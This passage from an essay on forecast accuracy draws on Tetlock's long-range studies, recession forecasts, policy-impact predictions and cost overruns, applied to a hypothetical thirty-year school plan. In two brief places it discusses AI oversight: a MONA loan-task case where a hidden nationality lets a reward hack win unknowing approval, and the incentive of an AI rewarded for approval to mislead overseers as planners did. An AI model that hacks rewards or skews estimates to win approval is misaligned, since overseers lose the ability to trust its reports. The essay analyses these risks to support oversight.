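A long horizon weakens the incentive to trade. According to the Manifold article, a trader has little reason to correct a price if a savings account pays more. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in thirty years costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks it has an 80% chance of paying. The expected profit is 60%, but the same money in a savings account at 4% interest would grow by 224%. A market could solve this by investing traders' stakes while they wait. Traders could also sell their contracts after a few years, but they would then be betting on what the next buyer will believe, which may have little to do with the state of schools in 2055.

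The committee would also have to define success now. Hanson thinks national income may be a good enough measure, and representatives could improve it by adding things like health, leisure and inequality. Someone would still have to decide how much historians and electricians are worth, relative to each other, to people not yet born. The bets could instead pay out according to the verdict of a committee in 2055. That would combine futarchy with leaving the judgement to later people, but traders would have a reason to predict that committee's opinion even if the plan had distorted it.

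Traders in a prediction market don't have to explain why they expect a high score. Farquhar and colleagues considered using such a market to supply the approval in MONA, and saw how this could be dangerous in their loan task. A trader who noticed the nationality hidden in a summary would correctly predict a high reward and push up the price, and the overseer would approve the hack without knowing about it. Similarly, if bets on the school plan paid out on exam results, a trader who realised the exams were going to get easier would profit by buying contracts and keeping quiet.

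## How quickly forecasts lose accuracy with time

Whether a committee, a simulator or a trader judges the school plan, the judgment depends on what the country will be like while the plan runs, such as how many teenagers it will have and which trades will be short of workers. Forecasts of these conditions, called state forecasts, are easier to score than impact forecasts, and one group of researchers has scored some after 25 years.

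### Political experts at one to five years

The best-known study of expert forecasts is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over two decades, he asked hundreds of political experts for probabilities on questions such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Popular accounts often say that the experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), for example, says this is generally true of top pundits.

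According to Cato Unbound, the average expert in Tetlock's research did slightly better than chance but slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicts more of the same. On a question with three possible answers, chance means giving each answer a probability of one third. More sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Experts also struggled to forecast their own field better than people from other fields did.

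In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock described overconfidence as the book's major finding. Events that experts were 90% sure would happen occurred only about 70% of the time. Such forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time, so overconfidence cancelled the benefit of what the experts knew. If they had said 70% instead, they would have had a better score of 0.21.

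The questions were also hard. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out (Econlib, 2005) that Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found too easy. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, but that this doesn't show they are wrong about what nearly all of them accept. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, replied that this was a fine hypothesis that someone should test. The school committee can take little reassurance from Caplan's distinction, because most of the questions that decide a thirty-year plan are controversial.

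Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of his experts "declined toward chance five years out", which some people take to mean that forecasting further ahead is futile. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser went back to the figures in Tetlock's book and found a smaller drop between short and long horizons than he had assumed from that description. The book's long-range category mostly covered three to five years, and none of the 25-year forecasts had yet come due.

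Muehlhauser also looked at a later series of tournaments, which the US intelligence community began in 2011. These identified superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as if they had guessed at random. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods too, but most tournament forecasts had horizons of six months or less.

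### Bombs and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few of his forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, about events up to 25 years away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored these forecasts, whose outcomes were known by 2022. The forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would test a nuclear weapon and officially declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose cases where change was conceivable, so they asked about Pakistan but not Iceland.

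The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two simple rules. Lower scores are better. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of such events that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the base-rate rule has an unfair advantage.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
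|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three horizons, experts on nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When the experts gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their advantage did not come simply from giving high probabilities more often. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage.

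The experts' error grew about 2.5 times faster with the forecast horizon on borders than on nuclear weapons. Some growth in error is unrelated to skill, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and rare events are easier to score well on. But this cannot explain the difference between the two subjects, because the base-rate rule's error rose by 0.08 on both. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was about a third of the rule's at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, it was about two-thirds at 10 years and almost nine-tenths at 25, so the experts had lost most of their advantage over the rule.

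Tetlock and colleagues also split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Resolution divided by uncertainty is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, and the square root of that share is a correlation, much like r in the model of choosing between two plans. This correlation is about 0.77 for the proliferation experts and 0.55 for the non-experts. For forecasts about borders, it is between 0.5 and 0.55 for both groups. These figures include easy cases, such as whether Sweden would build a bomb, and they concern states of the world rather than the effects of a policy, so the committee's r for the effects of a school plan could be much lower.

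### How much the 25-year results can support

The nuclear result depends entirely on India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. No other country on the list became a declared nuclear power. Only four forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as proliferation experts. The researchers asked for probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and told forecasters to enter zero for any chance closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the forecasts were zero. Forecasters typically answered all the nuclear questions in about an hour.

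The researchers deliberately picked subjects that change slowly and for fairly well-known reasons. They accept that sceptics can attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period of history. The study shows that some people could foresee some political events 25 years ahead, which a number of sceptics had called impossible, but it cannot show how common events that can be foreseen this far ahead are.

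The calm also affected who looked skilful. In 1997, proliferation experts gave an average 5% chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out, they would have scored worse than the non-experts, at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, because the Brier score penalises forecasters too little for underestimating them. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% has a Brier score of 0.98 and one who gave it 10% has 0.81, a difference of about a fifth. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the stated probability, is 4.6 for the first forecaster and 2.3 for the second. The difference matters to an overseer checking whether an adviser takes small risks of disaster seriously enough.

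People also make mistakes in extending a short forecast to a long one. If an event has the same probability f in every period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 10% chance every five years has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their 25-year estimates by less than this calculation implies, and the proliferation experts came closest to it. Raising the estimate too little can happen to make the longer forecast more accurate if the five-year estimate was too high. But a committee that estimates the chance of a teacher shortage in the next five years should at least do this calculation before deciding that the thirty-year risk is small.

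Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between forecasters at that distance is random error. Averaging removes this kind of error but cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes.

### Why older forecasts teach so little

Few other studies have scored forecasts over such long periods. Muehlhauser hoped to learn from the many predictions made in the 1960s and 1970s about the year 2000, but vague wording made this difficult. Most forecasters also did not say how confident they were, so their calibration cannot be checked. There was usually no simple rule or untrained group to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether they had foresight or just picked easy questions. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the most prominent studies ever checked the answers,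 so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

People who argue about long-range forecasting tend to swap anecdotes about predictions that look impressive in hindsight and predictions that failed. Open Philanthropy paid for a more systematic study of old forecasts, but Muehlhauser thought it too flawed to support major conclusions. For example, it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which makes little sense for a forecast of how large a population will be in a given year.

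Comparing forecasts with different horizons can also mislead, because people may ask easier questions about the distant future. "Will the education minister resign this year?" is harder to answer than "Will the country still have compulsory schooling in 2045?" Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants were no less accurate at longer horizons, but this doesn't necessarily mean its staff can predict events five years away as well as events one year away. To measure how fast accuracy declines, a researcher has to ask the same question at several horizons, as Tetlock did.

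### Recessions

Economists forecast growth every month and can soon check their forecasts against official statistics, so they should have had ample opportunity to learn from their errors. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined average private-sector forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and counted 153 of them.

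| When economists made the forecast | Recessions they predicted, out of 153 | Recessions they predicted that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

In April of the year before a recession, economists on average expected growth of about 3%, which was almost six percentage points too high. Even in October of the recession year, they missed 35 of the 153 recessions. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical. The economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never predicted a recession in a rich country more than a few months ahead (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

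By October of the year before each recession, economists had lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but not by enough. They may have lacked information, or they may have had more to lose from wrongly predicting a recession than to gain from correctly predicting one. An and colleagues found that economists underestimated booms in much the same way, which they consider some support for the idea that economists lacked information. Economic models may also be poor at producing large departures from normal growth.

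Economists can also predict recessions that don't happen. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a US recession within a year at 100% (Axios, *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy*, 2023). That December, 70% of economists in a Bloomberg poll expected one within twelve months (Fortune, 2023). The recession did not come, so the 100% forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

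Economists were poor at predicting recessions less than a year ahead, while a few proliferation experts did well at 25 years, so the length of the horizon alone is a weak guide to how far to trust a forecast. The exact question also matters. The school committee cannot know whether apprentices who finish in 2038 will look for work during a recession. But countries in the data were in recession about 12% of the time, so the committee can expect three or four recession years in thirty and check that the apprenticeship scheme could survive them.

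### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A more recent test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, included questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran it in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They forecast both near-term events and threats to humanity over the rest of the century, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including some on AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results.

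Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
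| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four surprises in the same direction suggest that the forecasters misjudged how fast AI was improving. One surprise alone would not prove that 2.3% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The same advances in language models led to all four surprises, so the four mistakes are not independent.

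The forecasters expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

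Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or things that change slowly, which simple rules tend to predict well. The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study also struggled to beat such rules. The school committee should therefore ask how a forecast, such as one of apprentice numbers, differs from the current trend and what evidence supports the difference.

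Forecasters who did well on the 38 short-range questions held much the same range of views about the risks to humanity by 2100 as those who did badly. The organisers had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views about the distant future deserve the most trust, but it didn't. Short-range skill may still help at long range, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. In Tetlock's data, the group that was more accurate about nuclear weapons in the early years also lost accuracy more slowly. But an overseer cannot settle a dispute about the end of the century by asking the most accurate forecasters, because they disagree with one another too.

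### What makes a subject predictable for decades

Some things change slowly because most of what determines them is already in place. One old forecast that Muehlhauser considers precise enough to check, made in 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figure was between 6.1 and 6.2 billion. One good forecast proves little by itself, as Muehlhauser's warning about anecdotes implies, but there is a clear reason this one was close. Most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. The school committee can estimate the number of sixteen-year-olds in 2040 from birth records, adjusting for deaths and migration. For 2055 it would also have to predict how many children people will have, which is much harder.

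It also helps if an event requires steps that take years and that outsiders can observe. A country needs a weapons programme, nuclear material and engineers before it can test a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answers to four questions might be enough to reproduce much of the experts' judgement:

- Does the country have an active weapons programme?
- Does it think its survival is threatened?
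- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, attacks or offers of help make it give up the programme?

One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Secession has no list of physical requirements like the one for building nuclear weapons, which may be why knowing more about borders did not help experts forecast it.

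Stability can also come from forces that push a system back towards its usual state, such as the pressure from other powers that deters many countries from building nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster where history nearly took another course, and where the pace of change can shift suddenly. AI fits the second description. A forecaster in 2022 who looked only at how often AI had recently reached milestones would have had little warning of how fast it was about to improve.

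Finally, the chance that something will happen within a long period is easier to estimate than its date. Tetlock and colleagues compare this to the work of a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Similarly, the committee could estimate the chance that some future government will end the lottery within thirty years without predicting which government will do it.

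Some of the things the school plan depends on are much easier to predict than others. The number of pupils is fairly predictable for the first half of the plan, and so is the number of today's teachers who will reach retirement age. The demand for electricians and historians in 2050 is much harder to predict, partly because it depends on what work AI will be doing by then. In 2022, neither superforecasters nor experts could predict AI's progress well even three years ahead.

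## How well experts predict what a policy will do

The committee needs impact forecasts to judge whether apprenticeships will improve the lives of the country's sixteen-year-olds in 2040, because knowing how many there will be is not enough. Researchers can check such forecasts against randomised trials, so several groups have asked experts to predict trial results before the results came out. Most of the trials measured effects within weeks or months, but a few measured them after five years or more.

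### Effects that appear quickly

Many short-run forecasts come from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study they are running and invite people to predict its results. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed the site's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. They had results for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was informative.

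Academics were only slightly more accurate than other people, and knowing the field of a particular study made no difference. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, so an adviser's certainty is not a reason for a committee to give their forecast extra weight. Past accuracy was a better guide, since people who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of superforecasters.

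*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared predictions made by 640 behavioural scientists in five earlier studies with those of very simple rules. Three of the studies concerned nudges, which are small prompts such as a reminder or a change of wording. In all three, the rule that no nudge has any effect predicted the results better than the scientists did.

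| What the scientists predicted | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week after a nudge to exercise | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people after a text message | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Extra people per 100 doing what a nudge encouraged, across 126 trials | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding holds up when repeated | 54% | 32% |

On the psychology findings, the scientists had a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always predicting 50%. In the set of 126 trials, scientists who had run more than five nudge trials of their own still overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points.

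Bowen's remaining study was an experiment that DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had used in *Predicting Experimental Results*. Participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under various incentives. Economists saw the results for three levels of pay and predicted the results of 15 other conditions. DellaVigna and Pope found that the average of 208 experts' forecasts predicted the results quite well, but Bowen found that the economists did no better than a straight line through the three results they had seen, which assumes that people respond only to the pay they expect. For example, the economists expected a two-week delay in payment to cut scores by 71 points out of about 2,000, but it cut them by only 25. Both findings can be true because individual forecasts varied widely and the average beat 96% of them.

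Scatter mattered a great deal in the flu study. The scientists' average squared error was about 64, and their average overestimate of 2.4 vaccinations per 100 people explains only 2.4², or about 6, of that. Averaging their forecasts could remove much of the rest, but the remaining error would still be at least 6, compared with 4.8 for predicting no effect at all.

Forecasts can therefore be informative and still be less accurate than always predicting zero effect. Suppose experts predict three times the true size of every effect, roughly as they did in the 126 nudge trials. They would rank any list of programmes perfectly, but for an effect of size x, their squared error would be (3x − x)² = 4x², four times the error from predicting zero. The committee could safely ask such experts which of two new reforms is better, but not whether either is worth adopting. For example, suppose the disruption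 caused by the school plan outweighs any gain below 0.1 standard deviations. If the experts forecast a gain of 0.2, the plan would look clearly worthwhile, but the true gain would be about 0.07, so adopting it would be a mistake.

DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to adjust for this by shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimate of how much people exaggerate, and the table suggests that this varies a great deal. The exercise forecasts were about fifteen times too high, but the flu forecasts were only about two times too high.

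Forecasters may also expect an effect where a trial finds none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. In fact 6.6% and 5.2% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists' median forecasts were much less accurate, at 30% and 40%, but these were 10 points apart rather than 15, and so slightly closer on the effect of the AI. An adviser can therefore be worse at predicting outcomes without being worse at predicting the effect of an intervention.

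### One expert or thirty

The results in Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* are somewhat encouraging if the committee only wants to know which of two plans is better. Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The programmes included psychotherapy and soft-skills training, and the outcomes included employment and COVID-19 vaccination. An individual expert picked the better of two policies 65% of the time. When Otis averaged the forecasts of 30 randomly chosen experts, the average was right 86% of the time, or 92% when the trial had found a fairly clear difference between the two policies. For groups of ten, the figure was about 83%.

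In the earlier model of choosing between two plans, a judge who is right 65% of the time has an r of about 0.45, and one who is right 86% of the time has an r of about 0.9. Consulting thirty experts instead of one would therefore double the committee's share of the possible gain.

A small extension of the model can show when a crowd helps this much. Suppose each expert's estimate is the true difference between the policies plus two errors, one that all the experts share and one that is the expert's own. Let s and u be the typical sizes of the shared and personal errors, as multiples of the typical true difference. Averaging n experts shrinks only the personal errors, so for the average:

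r² = 1 / (1 + s² + u²/n)

Otis's results for one expert and for thirty fit this formula if s is about 0.3 and u about 1.9. With those values, ten experts would be right 81% of the time, close to what he found. Almost all of the error was personal, which is why averaging worked so well. The next table keeps the personal error the same and increases the shared error.

| Size of shared error | One expert picks the better policy | Thirty experts pick the better policy |
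|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 86% |
| 1 | 64% | 74% |
| 2 | 61% | 65% |

The committee's experts would probably share much larger errors about a thirty-year plan than Otis's experts did about his trials, because they would all rely on the same data from the entrance-exam era and none would know what AI will do to the job market. Consulting more of them would then add little.

Experts can share large errors even about a quick experiment. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes a study in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and counted how many people returned them. Economists expected people to return 69% of empty wallets, 69% of those holding $13 and 66% of those holding $94. People actually returned 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists thought more money would make no difference or slightly reduce returns, but it greatly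 increased them, and asking more economists would not have corrected the error.

Evans and colleagues gathered 104 papers that included forecasts of social-science results. They tested six ways of combining forecasts, such as taking the mean, the median or the most pessimistic forecast, to choose between two policies. Only some of the six beat random guessing. Otis's 86% may therefore be better than a committee should expect, even for policies with quick results.

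### An aid programme after eleven years

In Sierra Leone, a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) gave villages grants to choose and run their own small projects, such as wells, latrines and floors for drying crops. The organisers picked half of 236 villages by lot. Between 2005 and 2009, each of those chosen received about $5,000 and six months of help with running meetings and including women and young men in decisions. Supporters of this kind of aid hope it will improve local institutions as well as buildings, because people who have learned to organise one project should find the next one easier. The World Bank spent $85 billion on such programmes over two decades.

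For *Long Run Effects of Aid* (2021), Casey, Glennerster and colleagues went back to all 236 communities in 2016. Before analysing the new data, they asked 126 experts to predict the results. The experts included officials in Sierra Leone, staff of international agencies, professors and economics students. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. "Infrastructure" includes local economic activity, and "institutions" includes trust, collective action and participation in local decisions.

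| Outcome | Effect in 2009 | Experts' average forecast for 2016 | Researchers' own forecast for 2016 | Effect in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 0.298 | 0.218 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Institutions | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.008 | 0.062 |

The average forecast for infrastructure was off by 0.014, compared with 0.094 for a forecast that the 2009 effect would last unchanged, so the experts as a group predicted fairly well how much the effect would fade. Their average forecast for institutions was off by 0.033, about the same as a forecast of no change since 2009.

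Individual forecasts varied widely around the averages, ranging from 0 to 0.5 for infrastructure. On institutions, policymakers and students in Sierra Leone predicted an effect of around 0.25, about four times the true one. Eleven of the 23 professors predicted exactly zero, which was too low. Policymakers and students in rich countries were about right on average. The researchers, who had studied the programme for more than a decade, were too pessimistic about both outcomes. If the education ministry and the universities disagreed in the same way about the school plan, the average would depend on how many people the committee had invited from each.

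The experts did worst when predicting how people would respond to an offer. In 2016 the district councils ran a competition for $2,500 grants, and the research teams publicised it in every community. To enter, a community had to think of a project and fill in a fairly technical three-page form. The experts expected 42% of communities to enter, and one thought the sum "just too small" to be worth the effort, but 98% entered, more than any expert had predicted. The experts also expected the entry rate to be 7 percentage points higher in GoBifo communities than in the others, but there was no difference.

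The school committee will face many questions like this one, such as how many firms will take on apprentices for a given subsidy. Casey and colleagues say they do not know how to tell in advance which effects experts can predict. The committee could answer the subsidy question within a year by running a small pilot, so it has little reason to rely on anyone's forecast.

The experts made these forecasts in 2016 and 2017, not at the programme's launch in 2005, so they already knew much of what had happened to the country in those eleven years. The researchers also told some of them, chosen at random, what the effects had been in 2009. Forecasting at the launch would have been harder. Nobody would have thought then to forecast how the programme would affect the way villages coped with an epidemic, which was not among the twelve possible effects that the researchers and programme staff listed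 in 2005. Ebola killed more than 4,000 people in Sierra Leone in the outbreak that began in 2014, and there was weak evidence that the programme had helped, as GoBifo villages were slightly more likely to have passed by-laws to control the disease.

In the infrastructure results, about a third of the programme's effect disappeared in seven years, or roughly 5% a year if the rate was constant. In Tarsney's model, a programme whose effects fade at this rate delivers about a fifth of its total benefit after year 30. The true rate may be higher, because some of the villages received further grants from 2010 and the programme kept its staff until at least 2016.

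### Seven trials at five to ten years

One programme cannot show how well people forecast long-run effects in general. Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger ran a broader test in *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), using the seven trials described in Bernard's proposal. They collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 academics, experienced forecasters and members of the public.

Academics and experienced forecasters did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard and Schoenegger conclude that forecasting long-run effects is extremely difficult, even for people who are good at forecasting other things.

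The experienced forecasters beat the academics on the main measure, a logarithmic score that accounts for the whole range of results a person considers likely. Bernard reported on Manifund that he found no significant difference between the two groups when he looked only at each person's central estimate. The forecasters were better at judging how wrong they might be, though every group was overconfident. For an overseer, this advantage is useful but limited. A well-calibrated adviser would help the committee decide how much money to keep in reserve, but would not necessarily be better at saying whether later school entry is likely to help children.

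Bernard and Schoenegger also tested whether they could improve the forecasts by giving randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting practice, more details about the programme, or information about the place where it ran. They found no evidence that any of these made forecasts more accurate, which suggests that a longer briefing document may not solve the committee's problem.

The study's limits make it less discouraging than it sounds. Bernard expected the seven surveys to take about two hours in all, or about 17 minutes per trial, whereas a committee could spend months on one plan. With only seven trials, a couple of surprising results could also make everyone look inaccurate. Bernard recruited fewer experienced forecasters than he wanted. He had put his chance of recruiting thirty at 75% if he got the funding, and later wrote that he had been significantly overconfident. According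 to Vivalt, AI systems have since beaten simple benchmarks on a different set of economics trials.

### Official estimates checked afterwards

Governments have more time and staff than survey participants, and they must publish many of their estimates. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official predictions of what 28 regulations would cost with later studies of the actual costs. Most of the regulations were American rules on pollution or workplace safety. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 regulations, too low for three and about right for the rest.

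For rules from the two main American agencies, the predicted cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, was often accurate, and wrong predictions were about as likely to be too low as too high. Officials overestimated total costs largely because the rules achieved less than they had expected. Some firms did not comply, and officials had misjudged how much pollution there would have been without the rule. The benefits of those rules were therefore probably smaller than predicted too.

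The same could happen with the school plan. If the ministry expects 50,000 apprentices a year and firms take only 30,000, the scheme will cost less than planned. A committee that checked only the budget would think the forecast had been too pessimistic, even though the plan was reaching far fewer teenagers than intended.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, were an exception. Officials consistently overestimated the unit costs of these rules, partly because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen. An overseer could therefore be too pessimistic about a plan that leaves people free to find their own solutions, which is consistent with Hayek's argument.

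Planners of large building projects usually err in the other direction. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) examined 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries. Almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% across all projects and 45% for rail. The errors had not shrunk in 70 years, although planners had plenty of past projects to learn from. Flyvbjerg's team later studied demand forecasts and found that, on average, new railways carried about half the predicted number of passengers, while new roads carried about 10% more traffic than predicted.

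Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that planners were deliberately misleading the people who approved the projects, because honest errors should shrink with experience and should not nearly all favour approval. Optimism could also explain a steady bias, and projects often grow after approval, which also raises their cost. Whatever the cause, the estimates came from people who wanted the projects approved. An AI rewarded in training for winning approval would have the same incentive, which makes this evidence especially relevant to it.

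Flyvbjerg recommends a remedy that requires little foresight. The overseer adjusts the planner's estimate based on how similar projects turned out, instead of adding up the parts of the new project. Someone who approves a railway should add about 45% to its predicted cost unless there is good reason to expect it to differ from earlier ones. The school committee could do the same with earlier national school reforms. The method works less well for effects than for costs, because ministries know what they spent on past reforms but seldom know what would have happened without them.

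### Delays and accumulation

People make some errors even when they have all the facts they need. The management scholar John Sterman has tested this with problems about accumulation, in which a quantity rises or falls depending on the difference between inflow and outflow. For example, a bathtub fills whenever water enters faster than it drains, even if someone is turning the tap down.

Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding public complacency about climate change*, gave a problem of this kind to 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of whom had degrees in science, engineering or economics. The students read that people were emitting carbon dioxide about twice as fast as natural processes removed it from the air. They then sketched the future emissions and removal that would make the amount in the air level off. It levels off only when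 the two lines meet, but 84% of the students drew lines that didn't. Many made emissions level off too, copying the shape of the graph they had seen.

Delays cause similar trouble. In a game that Sterman analysed in 1989, four players run a supply chain for beer, from the brewery to the shop. Customer orders double early in the game and then stay constant. Deliveries take several weeks, so players see their stocks fall, order more, see no improvement and order more still. When the beer arrives, they have far too much. Teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a sensible ordering rule. Players knew how much they had already ordered but largely failed to take it into account.

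In *The Logic of Failure*, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes a simulation in which participants could do almost anything they liked to improve life in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Most improved the food supply and medical care, and at first things went well. The population then grew faster than the food supply, which caused a famine. As the simulated years passed, participants asked fewer questions and gave more orders.

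Dörner's results depend partly on the computer model, which he and his colleagues designed so that well-meant measures would have harmful side effects. His participants also worked alone on an unfamiliar problem, without the statisticians and software that a ministry has. Sterman's carbon problem is harder to dismiss on these grounds because its correct answer does not depend on anyone's model of society.

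Several quantities in the school plan accumulate, including the number of electricians. Suppose the country has 100,000 electricians, and 3,000 leave the trade each year. The plan doubles the number who qualify each year from 3,000 to 6,000. After ten years there are 130,000 electricians and wages are falling, so the ministry cuts the number of new apprentices to a level at which only 4,500 will qualify each year. If an apprenticeship takes four years, the cut has no effect on the number of electricians until year 14, when there are 142,000. The total then keeps growing by 1,500 a year, because more people still enter the trade than leave it. Many people would instead expect the total to start falling after the cut.

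The committee could avoid this mistake without foreseeing the 2040s by requiring whoever writes a plan, human or AI, to list each quantity that builds up, what adds to it, what reduces it and how long each change takes. Checking the sums would take an afternoon. The committee would still have to judge whether 6,000 teenagers a year will want to become electricians, and the experts' 42% for the grant competition is a reason to test that on a small scale first.

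## Whether early results reveal the long-run outcome

A small pilot helps only if its early results point the same way as its later ones. A committee that tries a later school start in 200 schools will have reading scores within three years, but it wants to know how the children will fare as adults. Researchers have followed a few programmes long enough to compare early results with later ones.

### A youth programme after three, eleven and thirty years

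In the 1930s the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot set up a programme to help boys from poor parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, stay out of trouble. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study was the first randomised trial in criminology. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. Psychologists sorted 650 boys into pairs matched on 142 characteristics, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help and which would get none. From 1939 to 1945, counsellors visited the chosen boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop some pairs, leaving 253 pairs.

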